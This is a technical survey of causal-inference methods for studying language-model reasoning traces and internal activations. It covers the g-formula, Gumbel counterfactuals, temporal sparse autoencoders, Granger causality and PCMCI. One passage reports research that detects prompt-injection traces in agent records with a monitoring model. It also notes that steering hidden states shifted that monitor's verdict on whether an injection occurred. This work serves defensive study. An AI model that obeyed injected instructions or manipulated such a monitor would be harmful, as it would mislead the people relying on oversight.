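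Taking all the text between the step and the answer as the mediator avoids the problem, because no intervening text is left out. The calculation still assumes that chance events in the answer are independent of chance events in the mediator, even when the two belong to different hypothetical runs. Robins and the statistician Thomas Richardson objected that no randomised trial could test this assumption. With a language model, it needs no test because the software draws a new random number for every token. For ordinary data, *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (2026) develops estimators for effects along chosen paths with repeated treatments and several mediators.

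### Two assumptions, and weighting

Using the g-formula on recorded data requires two main assumptions. Sequential ignorability means that, among traces with the same recorded history, the choice to take an action is unrelated to how the trace would have turned out under each option. In symbols, for the two-step example,

$$Y(s,a) \perp S, \qquad Y(s,a) \perp A \mid S=s,\, L=l$$

Positivity means that each action under study has some chance of occurring after every history. If the model always checked wrong results, no recorded trace would show how often it recovers from a wrong result without checking.

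Sequential ignorability is easy to violate when the analyst's variables are coarse. Suppose the model writes a check mainly when its calculation looks messy, and messy calculations more often lead to wrong answers even when $L$ is right. An analyst who records only whether $L$ is right would then wrongly attribute to the check some of the wrong answers that are due to messy calculations.

Marginal structural models, another of Robins's methods, reach the same averages by weighting the traces. Each trace counts in inverse proportion to the probability of the actions it took, given its history:

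$$W = \frac{1}{P(S)\,P(A \mid S, L)}$$

In the first example, without the setup, a checked trace with a right $L$ gets a weight of $1/0.2 = 5$, and a checked trace with a wrong $L$ gets $1/0.8 = 1.25$. The 100 checked traces with a right $L$ and the 400 with a wrong $L$ then count as 500 each. The weighted success rate is 70%, the same as forcing a check would produce. The weights create an imaginary population in which checking does not depend on $L$.

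The "model" in the name is a simple equation for how the average outcome depends on the actions, such as a constant plus a fixed number of points per check. Long traces require such an equation because 20 yes-or-no decisions allow over a million sequences, and hardly any two traces will follow the same one. The method's main weakness is extreme weights. A trace in which ten successive decisions each had a probability of 0.2 would get a weight of almost ten million, and a few such traces could determine the estimate.

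### Computing the formula by rerunning the model

An experimenter can restart a language model from any point in a trace as many times as they like, whereas a patient lives through an illness only once. The experimenter can therefore compute the g-formula by simulation, without estimating any of its terms from recorded data. For the two-step example, the experimenter writes the setup after the question, lets the model compute $L$, inserts the check, lets the model finish, and records whether the answer is right. Repeating this gives the average for one pair of actions. For 1,000 runs with a forced check and 1,000 without, the margin of error on the 10-point difference would be about 4 points.

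Friedberg and colleagues give the same procedure for online experiments, but they first have to fit one statistical model of $L$ and another of the outcome. Fitting these models causes a problem that Robins called the null paradox. Richardson and Rotnitzky explain that standard equations for $L$ and the outcome generally can't both be correct when the actions have no effect, so in a large enough study, the procedure will show an effect that does not exist. With a language model, the network itself generates both quantities, so no equations have to be fitted.

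Sequential ignorability also holds automatically, because once the full text so far is fixed, the next token depends only on an independent random draw. The assumption can fail only when an analyst replaces the full text with a summary such as "$L$ is right".

Positivity is less secure because the top-p cutoff and greedy decoding rule out many tokens. An experimenter can still insert text the model would never have written and let it continue, but the result then describes how the model reacts to foreign text, which may be a poor guide to the effects of its own steps. "Forcing a check" can also mean inserting any of many different sentences, and their effects may differ. One way to handle this is to let the model write the check in its own words and average the effects over the versions it produces.

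These experiments require writing part of the model's reply for it, which the public interfaces to GPT, Claude and Gemini generally don't allow, as Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) note in *STATe-of-Thoughts*. An analyst who has only recorded traces from such a model needs the fitted methods, as an epidemiologist does. The R package *gfoRmula* implements one of them. Models that reason in vectors instead of words allow similar interventions if their internal states are accessible, and *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) intervened on the steps of two such systems.

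### Proposals to use these methods on model reasoning

Bamberger and colleagues come close to applying Robins's methods. Their system builds an argument in steps. At each step, a controller chooses a type of reasoning and a subtopic, such as an example about existing plastic bans, and a language model writes a passage whose opening matches that choice. An evaluator scores the unfinished arguments and drops the weaker ones.

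For each of several debate topics, they generated 5,000 three-step arguments and fitted regressions that predicted language models' judgments of each argument's quality from the chosen actions. Including the position and order of the actions improved the predictions. But they did not interpret the coefficients as causal effects, because the controller chose each action in light of the steps before it, the same feedback that made the check look harmful. The evaluator is another difficulty, because an argument with a weak first step survives only if something else about it is good.

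They ran one experiment closer to a causal test. They used the regression to pick 50 promising sequences that had never occurred, forced the system to follow them, and compared the resulting arguments with those from randomly chosen new sequences. Arguments from the promising sequences won 78.7% of the comparisons. Intervening on whole sequences gives better evidence than the regression, but it does not give the effect of any single step. They compared only arguments of similar length, and length is partly a result of the actions, so this adjustment has the same weakness as adjusting for $L$ when estimating the effect of the setup.

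Bamberger and colleagues suggest future work using marginal structural models, g-computation, inverse probability weighting and mediation analysis. They also suggest having the controller choose actions at random, which would make sequential ignorability true by design. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied these methods to a language model's reasoning. Experiments that resample a step and let the model continue do estimate total effects, but usually for one step at a time.

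### One trace with its random draws held fixed

All the effects so far are averages. But someone reading a particular trace in which the model made a mistake, checked, and answered correctly often wants to know whether it would have failed without the check. This is a counterfactual question about the same run, with the same random draws and only the check removed.

Robins became interested in causation because he regularly had to answer a question like this when testifying in workers' compensation cases, where he was asked whether it was "more probable than not" that chemicals at work had caused an illness. He and the epidemiologist Sander Greenland later proved that even data free of confounding can only narrow that probability to a range.

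The checking example has the same limits. Out of 100 runs with a wrong $L$, each with its own random draws, we expect 50 to succeed with a check and 30 without. If the 30 that would succeed without a check are all among the 50 that succeed with one, then 20 of the 50 successes depended on the check, or 40%. If none of the 30 are among the 50, all 50 successes depended on it. So the probability that this trace's success depended on its check is between 40% and 100%. More reruns would estimate the two success rates more precisely, but they would not narrow this range, because no ordinary rerun shows the outcome of the same random draws both with and without the check.

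On a computer, an experimenter can save the random numbers and use them again, but the answer then depends on how the software turns them into tokens. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four options, with probabilities of 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%. An intervention changes these to 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. Suppose the original run chose option 2, and the software lays the probabilities end to end, as the sampling function $g$ does. With the options in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the same random number now selects option 3. With the order 1, 2, 4, 3, it selects option 4. If option 2 comes first, it selects option 2 again. The order doesn't change any option's probability, so no experiment on the outputs could reveal which order is right.

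The change to option 3 is especially odd, because the intervention made option 3 less likely and left option 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition that excludes such cases, called counterfactual stability. The outcome may change from $i$ to $j$ only if the intervention raised the probability of $j$ relative to that of $i$. They show that a construction called Gumbel-max satisfies it. The software gives every token $v$ in the vocabulary its own random number $u_t(v)$ at each position $t$, converts it into noise with a bell-like but lopsided distribution named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, and picks the token with the highest total:

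$$x_t = \arg\max_v \big[\, \ell_t(v) + \gamma_t(v) \,\big], \qquad \gamma_t(v) = -\log\big(-\log u_t(v)\big)$$

Here $\ell_t(v)$ is the model's score for the token before the softmax. Choosing tokens this way reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, applied this construction to language models. Most recorded text is saved without the noise used to generate it, so they first sample noise values that would have produced every token in the text. They then change the model and generate again with the same noise. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B, they found that edits meant to be narrow had side effects. For example, an edit aimed at gender also changed unrelated completions. McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, use recovered noise to produce improved versions of student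 essays that stay close to the originals. They add a setting that strengthens or weakens the noise, which is useful for teaching but no longer replays the original process exactly.

Gumbel-max is one choice among many. Ravfogel and colleagues show that if independent noise is added to each token's score and the token with the highest total is chosen, the noise must be Gumbel to match the softmax. They justify this selection rule mainly by its long use in research on human choices, and they acknowledge that other mechanisms fit the same probabilities. Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, prove that Gumbel-max does not keep the original outcome as often as it could. By their formula, the run in the four-option example would stay with option 2 in 77% of cases and move to option 4 in the rest. The end-to-end method gave 0% or 100%,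 depending on the order of the options. Some of the side effects that Ravfogel and colleagues found in individual texts could therefore come from the choice of noise model rather than the edit.

Replaying noise is even less informative when the experimenter adds or removes a step, because the noise is tied to token positions. If a check takes 30 tokens, removing it moves every later sentence 30 positions earlier, so those sentences are paired with noise that was originally used for different words. The resulting continuation is little different from a fresh sample, whatever the noise model.

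The average effect does not depend on any of this, since it can be calculated from the two success rates alone. Shared noise can still reduce the number of runs needed to estimate it. After a wrong $L$, if every run that succeeds without a check also succeeds with one, measuring the 20-point effect takes about a third as many pairs of runs as with independent noise. Lorberbom and colleagues train the noise mechanism to make such estimates as precise as possible.

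## Choosing the variables and the time step

An experimenter has to define a step before measuring its effect. A step could be a token, a sentence, a stage of the argument or a whole turn of a conversation. The experimenter also has to choose what to record at each step and which later event to explain. A poor choice can hide a real effect or make it appear reversed.

### Units, variables and outcomes

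The model generates one token at a time, so at the token scale the generation equations hold exactly and the order of events is known. But a trace can contain thousands of tokens, most of which mean little alone, and a single word is not a reliable sign of what the model is doing. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which expresses backtracking without the word "wait". The word can also appear where there is no backtracking, as in "Please wait by the entrance".

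A sentence usually does one thing, and an experimenter can replace it whole to score its importance. Sentences averaged about 29 tokens in the traces that Bogdan and colleagues collected. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) represents each step by the hidden state at the line break that ends it. Attention can carry information from the whole step into that state. A reasoning step of several sentences, such as a calculation or a check, is closer to how people describe an argument, but two readers may draw its boundaries differently. Turns suit long conversations, where researchers often want to know which exchange changed the model's behaviour.

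Text is a convenient variable because anyone can read it, the record is exact, and we can sample alternatives from the model. Hidden states also include what the model computed but did not write, such as the planned rhyme, but they are hard to read, and in recorded runs they never vary while the text stays the same. Features are easier to read than hidden states, but any result then depends on how well the features describe those states.

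The final answer is usually the easiest outcome to score, but a step can redirect much of the reasoning without changing the answer. Using the next sentence as the outcome captures these local effects, but requires a rule for when two differently worded sentences count as the same. For safety questions, the natural outcome is often an action, such as sending an email. If harmful actions are rare, estimating their probability takes many runs.

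### Why ordinary sparse autoencoders fit badly

Researchers often get features from a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each hidden state from a small number of active features. Let $h_t$ be the hidden state at token $t$, $z_t$ its feature activations, and $D$ a matrix whose columns are the features' directions. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \lVert h_t - D z_t \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z_t) \Big)$$

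where $R$ penalises active features. Each term involves a single token, so shuffling the tokens would leave the total unchanged. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that this amounts to assuming that the features at one token are independent of those at every other, and that the number of active features follows the same distribution throughout the text.

Hidden states violate both assumptions. Lubana and colleagues found that the states at the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one. The number of dimensions needed to describe a hidden state also grew steadily with its position in the text. When they grouped the tokens of a story by their ordinary features, the groups mostly contained similar words and did not correspond to the story's events.

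### Autoencoders that use the order of the text

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, set aside 20% of the features as "high-level" and train them to change little between neighbouring tokens. Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the high-level activations at token $t$ of passage $i$, in a batch of $N$ passages, and let $s$ measure how similar two vectors are. The training objective adds the term

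$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

and a matching term with the two tokens' roles exchanged. A passage scores well if its high-level features resemble those at its own previous token more than those in other passages, which stops the features from becoming constant everywhere.

In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, these autoencoders reconstructed hidden states about as well as ordinary autoencoders did. Simple classifiers trained on their features were better at identifying the subject of an exam question and about as good at identifying parts of speech. However, the results depend on which tokens the designer treats as neighbouring. In a smaller model, comparing each token with a random earlier one raised accuracy at identifying which question a token came from by 0.11, but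 lowered accuracy on grammar by 0.10.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid fixing the groups in advance. Each feature $j$ has a state $m_{j,t}$ that fades at its own learned rate $\lambda_j$ and rises with new activations $a_{j,t}$:

$$m_{j,t} = \lambda_j \, m_{j,t-1} + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_{j,t}$$

The autoencoder reconstructs the hidden state from these fading states, so training raises $\lambda_j$ only if retaining the feature helps reconstruct the hidden state at later tokens. Half of the fading state remains after about seven tokens at $\lambda_j = 0.9$, and after about 690 tokens at 0.999, the highest value allowed. Most features were fast, and a few were slow. Fast features were relatively more active on nouns, and slow ones on punctuation and conjunctions.

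Luo and colleagues tested whether slow features retain signs of a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in material that an AI agent reads. They ran Gemma 2 2B over records of agents' tasks, trained a classifier at the end of the untrusted text, and applied it up to 350 tokens later. Classifiers using fast features or ordinary autoencoders worked best at first but fell towards chance, while those using slow features kept more of the signal. Pushing the hidden state along the slow features' directions also changed Gemma's judgement about whether an injection had occurred. Gemma was only monitoring the agents, so the experiment does not show that such features affected the agents' actions. For studying when something happened, $a_{j,t}$ is a better variable than $m_{j,t}$, which is designed to include earlier activations.

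Lubana and colleagues' own method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each hidden state into a part predictable from context and a new part:

$$h_t \approx D z_t^{\text{pred}} + D z_t^{\text{new}}$$

An attention step computes $z_t^{\text{pred}}$, the predictable part, as a weighted average of information from earlier hidden states. Training minimises the reconstruction error and applies the sparsity penalty only to $z_t^{\text{new}}$, so only the new part has to be independent from token to token. Reconstruction was about as good as with ordinary autoencoders. In 50 invented stories, the predictable part was much more similar between tokens of the same event than between tokens of different events. In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, the predictable part connected the words according to the correct reading, while ordinary autoencoder features connected them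 according to the misleading one.

The split does not cleanly separate information from earlier words from what the latest word added, because the "predictable" part depends partly on the current hidden state, which the attention step uses to decide which earlier states to combine. An analyst looking for causes should not discard this part, since a plan that the model made earlier and still holds would probably fall mostly within it.

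### Autoencoders for longer spans

Der and colleagues use features of whole turns in their graphs of conversations. To learn these features, they train an ordinary autoencoder on the average hidden state $\bar h$ of each turn, minimising $\lVert \bar h - \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(\bar h)) \rVert^2$. Averaging removes details that change from token to token and keeps what many tokens share. In one example, a model wrongly stated that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged features represented the reply as a wrong answer to a number puzzle, while the token features represented only digits and arithmetic.

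Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a judge, chose the turn-averaged features over the most strongly active token features as the more complete description of a turn in 79.7% of comparisons. Token features were better for picking the right text out of ten, at 95.0% against 73.9%, because they often refer to particular words. The result for turn averages depends somewhat on the judging method. When the researchers wrote the start of Sonnet's reply, its choices became no better than chance, although a smaller judge chose turn averages more often whether or not they started its reply. Der and colleagues also trained a nested version, in which half of the features reconstruct the average and the full set reconstructs each token.

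Wang and colleagues used chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. One version of their method reconstructs a chunk's own average, and another predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk, which favours shared subject matter over wording. With the first version, 34.8% of sampled features represented a high-level concept, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary autoencoder. After the researchers removed cue words, this version still found 66% of backtracking passages, while the two token-level methods found under 5%.

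Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, train an encoder to compress a reasoning step into a sparse vector, and a decoder to reconstruct the step from that vector and the earlier steps, so the vector needs to hold only what the step added. Classifiers could predict a step's length and first word far more accurately from the step vector than from token features. They also predicted whether a step was correct more accurately from the step vector on easier mathematics problems, but token features were slightly better on harder ones.

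Yang and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that models partly represent such properties while writing, because the encoder processes each step only after it is finished. The encoder is also a separately trained small model, so its features describe the text but may not describe the hidden states of the model that wrote it.

### How long activations stay correlated

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured how similar hidden states remain as the distance between tokens grows. Let $\phi_t^{(\ell)}$ be the hidden state at layer $\ell$, shifted to have an average of zero and scaled to an average squared length of one. The correlation at a distance of $\tau$ tokens is

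$$c_\ell(\tau) = E\big[\phi_{T-\tau}^{(\ell)} \cdot \phi_T^{(\ell)}\big]$$

Correlations fade more slowly with distance in deeper layers. One experiment investigated why by training a small transformer on an artificial language in which each symbol expands into two others, five times over, to produce 32 tokens. A symbol one level above the tokens governs two of them, a symbol two levels above governs four, and so on. In the trained model, correlations dropped at the distances where the governing symbols' spans ended. In one of the deeper layers, the persistent representation of these symbols accounted for 55–95% of the correlation. Each part of the pattern appeared during training as the model learned the corresponding level.

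Real text has no known hidden symbols, so they used autoencoder features from five open models. Features stayed active for longer in deeper layers, roughly in line with the correlations. Shuffling the tokens largely removed this trend, so it was not simply due to deep features being active more often. When they subtracted each passage's average hidden state, however, the total correlation levelled off in the second half of the network, so some of its growth with depth comes from a component shared by the whole passage.

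Removing one persistent feature lowered the correlation by 3–13%, while removing an active but short-lived one lowered it by at most 0.7%. The experiment subtracted each feature from the recorded vectors without rerunning the model, so it shows how much each feature contributes to the correlation but not whether earlier states caused later ones. A common cause, such as the topic of the passage, could produce the same correlation.

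### Averages, lags and changing conditions

Averaging over a sentence loses the order of events within it. Effects with short delays then look simultaneous with their causes, as *On the Three Demons in Causality in Finance* (2024) explains. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026), for example, averages hidden states across tokens before extracting concepts, which loses the order of those tokens.

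Coarse records can also make cause and effect appear reversed. In an invented example, a plan feature switches on for ten tokens at a time, and each burst causes a word feature to switch on for ten tokens, starting ten tokens after the plan starts. Sentences are 30 tokens long, the plan can start anywhere in one, and the analyst records only whether each feature was active in each sentence. If the plan starts at one of the first 20 positions, the word feature appears in the same sentence and the plan ends before the next. If it starts at one of the last ten, the word feature does not appear until the next sentence, and in nine of those ten cases the plan is still active there. The word feature therefore seems to switch the plan off, although it has no effect on the plan. Recording each feature's average activation per sentence can mislead in the same way when the bursts vary in length and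 strength.

*Algorithms of causal inference for the analysis of effective connectivity* explains that a coarse record hides the cause's detailed state, which influences both the effect and the cause's next recorded value. According to *The Granularity Paradox* (2026), Tiao and Wei showed in 1976 that aggregation can make a one-way influence look like feedback.

*Measuring the Arrow of Time* (2026) calculates how adding up successive observations changes the evidence of direction. In a fast-changing system, the evidence fell to 63% of its original strength with two steps per period, 10.6% with five and 1.4% with ten. In a slow system, it first rose to 119% and then fell to 28%. Finding no effect between 29-token sentences is therefore weak evidence against an effect between tokens. Using one hidden state per sentence can also hide an effect. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological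 time series* (Yuan and Shou, 2022) gives an example in which recording only every second step makes a real signal disappear.

Many predictive tests also assume that a cause acts after a fixed delay. One is Granger causality, which tests whether adding one series' past improves predictions of another made from its own past. But a model may use an intermediate result in the next sentence or fifty sentences later. *Variable-lag Granger Causality and Transfer Entropy for Time Series Analysis* (Amornbunchornvej, Zheleva and Berger-Wolf, 2020) allows the delay to vary by stretching one series to match the other before testing. The stretching has to keep events in order, so it would not suit a trace where the model uses its second result immediately and its first much later.

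Causal relationships also change over the course of a trace. While a model reads a question, its hidden states cannot affect the next token because the user has already written it, but they can once the model starts writing. A test that pools both stages mixes two causal relationships. The relationships probably also differ between the model's working and its final answer, although direct measurements seem to be lacking. A cautious analyst would test each stage separately.

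Finally, one concept can split over several features. Lubana and colleagues prove that if an autoencoder allows too few active features for the local complexity of the hidden states, two nearby states can activate different sets of features even when reconstruction is good. One feature may then turn off and another turn on while the concept is still present, which would look like a change in the model's reasoning. Suppressing only one feature could also make the concept seem unimportant. Grouping related features and intervening on all of them reduces this risk.

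These are reasonable starting choices for some common questions:

| Question | Unit | Variable | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model plan this word? | Token | Hidden state or features at one position | The later word |
| Did this sentence help the model get the answer right? | Sentence | Text | Final answer |
| What made the model backtrack? | Reasoning step | Text, with chunk features to detect backtracking | Whether the next step backtracks |
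| Did a hidden instruction affect an agent much later? | Token, over hundreds of tokens | Slow features of the agent's own model | The agent's action |
| Which exchange changed the model's behaviour? | Turn | Text and turn-averaged features | The later reply |

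## Screening recorded activations with predictive tests

With 1,000 features and delays of up to 20 tokens, there are about 20 million possible links from one feature to another, far too many to test by intervention. Predictive tests can shorten the list with little computation because they need only recorded activations. If the past activations of one feature improve predictions of another, the first may be influencing the second, although a third factor that influences both can produce the same pattern.

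### Granger causality

The economist Clive Granger turned an idea of the mathematician Norbert Wiener into a statistical test in 1969. Let $b_t$ be the activation of a target feature at token $t$, and $a_t$ the activation of a possible source. The analyst fits two regressions. One predicts the target from its own last $p$ values, and the other adds the last $q$ values of the source:

$$b_t = c + \sum_{k=1}^{p} \beta_k b_{t-k} + \varepsilon_t$$

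$$b_t = c' + \sum_{k=1}^{p} \beta'_k b_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{q} \gamma_k a_{t-k} + \varepsilon'_t$$

The standard measure, as Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009) explain in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, is the log ratio of the two error variances:

$$F_{a \to b} = \ln \frac{\mathrm{var}(\varepsilon_t)}{\mathrm{var}(\varepsilon'_t)}$$

It is zero if the source's past adds nothing, but even then an estimate from $n$ observations will be slightly above zero by chance. In large samples, $n$ times this estimate follows a chi-square distribution with $q$ degrees of freedom, so the analyst reports a link when the value is too large to be likely under that distribution.

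If the source reduces the error variance by 2%, $F$ is about 0.0202, and with 1,000 observations the test value is 20.2. This is significant if the regression used one past value of the source, because the 5% threshold is then 3.8. With 20 past values the threshold rises to 31.4, and the same improvement could easily be due to chance.

Analysts usually choose the number of lags with a criterion that penalises extra coefficients. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), which used Granger tests to study how language models affect human writing, used such a criterion to choose a number of lags from 1 to 24. It first checked that each series was stationary, meaning that properties such as its mean and variance stayed constant over time.

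Features from sparse autoencoders are zero at most tokens, so linear regression with normally distributed errors fits them poorly. Neurons pose the same problem because they fire in brief spikes. Krumin and Shoham (2010), in *Multivariate Autoregressive Modeling and Granger Causality Analysis of Multiple Spike Trains*, treated spikes as random events whose rate depends on a hidden, continuous signal, and ran the Granger analysis on the hidden signals. To test a connection, they deleted it from the fitted model, simulated new spikes and compared them with the real ones. In a simulated chain of three neurons, testing the neurons in pairs produced a false direct link from the first to the third. The link disappeared when they added the second neuron's past to both regressions.

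### Transfer entropy

Transfer entropy measures how much the source's past reduces uncertainty about the target, beyond what the target's own past already tells. Writing $a^-$ and $b^-$ for the two pasts, it is a conditional mutual information, measured in bits:

$$T_{a \to b} = I(b_t \,;\, a^- \mid b^-) = E\left[\log_2 \frac{p(b_t \mid b^-, a^-)}{p(b_t \mid b^-)}\right]$$

Unlike the regressions, this definition does not assume a linear relationship. Barnett and colleagues proved that for Gaussian variables the two measures are the same up to a constant. With natural logarithms, $F = 2T$. In bits, as *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) writes it for a single lag,

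$$T_{a \to b} = \frac{1}{2} \log_2 \frac{\mathrm{var}(\varepsilon_t)}{\mathrm{var}(\varepsilon'_t)}$$

The source that reduced the error variance by 2% therefore transfers about 0.015 bits per token.

Non-Gaussian data require estimating the probabilities themselves, which is hard. Barnett and colleagues warn that the obvious method, dividing the values into bins and counting, often fails to converge to the right answer. Recording only whether each feature is active makes counting feasible for very short histories. The number of combinations to count grows from eight with one past value of each feature to about two trillion with 20.

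The logarithm inside the average can also be evaluated at each token. *Local Granger Causality* (2020) shows how to calculate these values exactly for Gaussian data. They indicate where in a trace the source's past was informative about the target, which an average over thousands of tokens does not show.

### PCMCI

Adding the past of every other feature to the regressions guards against common drivers, but it makes real links harder to detect. Runge, Nowack and colleagues (2019) demonstrate this in *Detecting and quantifying causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets*, using a known link from Pacific sea temperatures to air temperatures in British Columbia. When they added seven artificial variables that had no effect on the air temperature, a test that conditioned on the past of all the variables found the real link in only 40% of repetitions.

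Their method, PCMCI, conditions on a few relevant variables. It found the link in more than 80% of repetitions. It is named after the PC algorithm and the "momentary conditional independence" test.

The first stage searches for each variable's parents, the earlier values that influence it directly. It starts with every variable at every lag and removes those not significantly associated with the target. It then tests each remaining candidate while holding the strongest other candidate fixed, then the two strongest, and so on. The significance threshold is lenient, so real parents usually remain, along with a few false ones.

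The second stage tests each possible link from $a_{t-\tau}$ to $b_t$, where $\tau$ is the delay. Let $\hat{P}$ be the set of parents from the first stage. PCMCI reports a link if the data reject the independence

$$a_{t-\tau} \perp b_t \;\Big|\; \hat{P}(b_t) \setminus \{a_{t-\tau}\},\; \hat{P}(a_{t-\tau})$$

Conditioning on the target's parents removes links due to recorded common drivers or intermediate steps. Also conditioning on the source's parents prevents false positives from variables that change slowly. The simplest test statistic is partial correlation, the correlation that remains after subtracting what the conditioning variables predict. Nonlinear tests also work but need more data.

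The result can be read causally only if the recordings include all common causes, relationships stay constant over time, and effects do not cancel exactly. PCMCI also assumes that no variable affects another within the same time step. Features at one token can violate this assumption, because a feature in a lower layer can influence one in a higher layer during the same forward pass. *Complex Dynamics in Psychological Data* (2025) describes a later version, PCMCI+, that includes same-step links.

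Two other methods are less suited to traces. Convergent cross mapping, which *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components* (2024) compares with PCMCI and others, tests whether $a$ drives $b$ by trying to reconstruct $a$ from the history of $b$. It assumes that both belong to one largely deterministic system, but sampling adds randomness at every token. Dynamic causal modelling comes from brain imaging. As Biswas and Shlizerman (2022) explain in *Statistical Perspective on Functional and Causal Neural Connectomics*, the researcher writes equations for unobserved brain activity and for how it produces the scanner's signal, then compares how well rival versions fit. The method assumes that these equations are realistic. Much of this modelling is unnecessary for a language model, because its activations can be recorded directly.

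### One screen, step by step

Suppose an analyst wants to find links among 1,000 features in a reasoning model, one token at a time. Information moves up a layer each time it passes through the cache, so a feature can affect a feature at a later token in the same layer only by changing a sampled token. To study effects through the cache, the analyst therefore needs source features from lower layers than the target features.

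The analyst next chooses the maximum lag, here 20 tokens. A longer maximum would catch slower effects but increase the number of tests proportionally. One trace rarely provides enough data, so the analyst pools many. A hundred traces as long as those Bogdan and colleagues collected would contain about 420,000 tokens. The lags must not cross from one trace into the next, so the first 20 tokens of each trace serve only as history.

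Each of the 1,000 features could influence 999 others at 20 different lags, which gives

$$1{,}000 \times 999 \times 20 = 19{,}980{,}000$$

tests. Testing all 20 lags of a pair together, as an ordinary Granger test does, reduces this to 999,000. If the analyst cares about only one target, such as a feature for backtracking, there are only 19,980 pairs of source and lag to test.

With a 5% threshold and no real links, the full set of tests would still report about a million. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving about 2.5 in a billion. Another approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported links that are false. The analyst sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and keeps the first $k$, where $k$ is the largest number for which

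$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

and $\alpha$ is the acceptable share, such as 5%.

These formulas depend on accurate p-values, which are hard to get because neighbouring tokens are not independent. A useful check is to pair each source with the target from a different trace of the same question. This preserves how each feature changes over time but breaks any connection between the two within a trace. If 5,000 links exceed some strength in the real data and 250 do in the mismatched data, about 5% of the 5,000 are probably false, meaning that the source does not help predict the target. Even when the source does help, the link can exist because something else drives both features.

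With so much data, significance alone is a weak filter. If the 420,000 tokens were independent, a single-lag link could pass even the Bonferroni threshold while reducing the error variance by less than 0.01%. The analyst should therefore rank the surviving links by strength, for example by partial correlation, and check the ranking on traces that weren't used to produce it. Runge and colleagues recommend their second-stage statistic for ranking links in large studies.

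The simplest screen computes a correlation for every pair of features at every lag. This takes about eight trillion multiplications, which a data-centre chip can do in seconds once the activations are recorded. PCMCI is slower, and Runge and colleagues' main simulations used at most 100 variables. A practical approach may be to run the simple screen on all 1,000 features and then apply PCMCI to the hundred or so that appear in the strongest links, though this may leave out some common drivers.

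### Tests on a language model's own activations

Few researchers have used these tools on what happens inside a language model. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, built the most detailed model of delayed links between features. They train an autoencoder whose features $z_t$ must also follow the equation

$$z_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{20} B_\tau z_{t-\tau} + M z_t + \epsilon_t$$

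The matrices $B_\tau$ hold delayed effects, $M$ holds effects within the same token, and $\epsilon_t$ is noise. Training penalises large entries in all three, so only a few links should remain. Under certain conditions, including sparse links and independent noise, the true features and links can provably be recovered. On artificial data with up to 1,024 variables, the recovered variables had an average correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones.

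They then applied the method to Pythia-160m, a small open model, using 50 million tokens from a public document collection and, in their main examples, 3,072 features. One delayed link in legal texts ran from a feature for "appeals" to one for "affirmed", the word a higher court uses when it upholds a decision. Another ran from nationalities, such as "Japanese", to the nouns that follow them. In a separate test on legal texts, the coefficient of the strongest link was about 20 times the standard deviation of all the coefficients, compared with 0.54 times for a regression on ordinary autoencoder features.

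These links between Pythia's activations must come from lower layers and from the habits of legal writers. One feature cannot have affected the other, because all the features come from the same layer and the model was reading existing documents, so earlier features could not influence later ones through sampled tokens. Suppressing the "appeals" feature would leave the later "affirmed" feature unchanged. The same method could reveal candidate causes in generated text, where an earlier feature can change which words the model writes.

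Before building their persistent autoencoder, Luo and colleagues ran a simpler predictive test. Adding feature activations from several tokens earlier improved an ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction of the current hidden state, while activations from shuffled documents did not help. They did not control for the hidden state's own past, so the result shows that information persists, but not that one feature influences another.

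Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models*, came closest to using causal discovery on generated text. They trained an autoencoder to have twelve features for symptoms of depression and mania, such as guilt and grandiosity. A model then answered the same 30 questions in each of 50 rounds. With each question, it saw only the other 29 questions and its answers to them from the previous round, so any influence between answers took exactly one round. In the first 25 rounds, the researchers strengthened one feature by adding its direction to the hidden states.

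They analysed the activations with J-PCMCI+, a version of PCMCI that combines data from several experimental conditions. In the open model Qwen3-32B, they found many positive links among the depression features and among the mania features, but few between the two groups. Steering gave more direct evidence. Strengthening one feature also activated related ones, many of which stayed active after the steering stopped. Because each round passed only written answers to the next, these links describe influence through text. The links also cover whole rounds of answers, so they cannot show which words or hidden states within an answer mattered.

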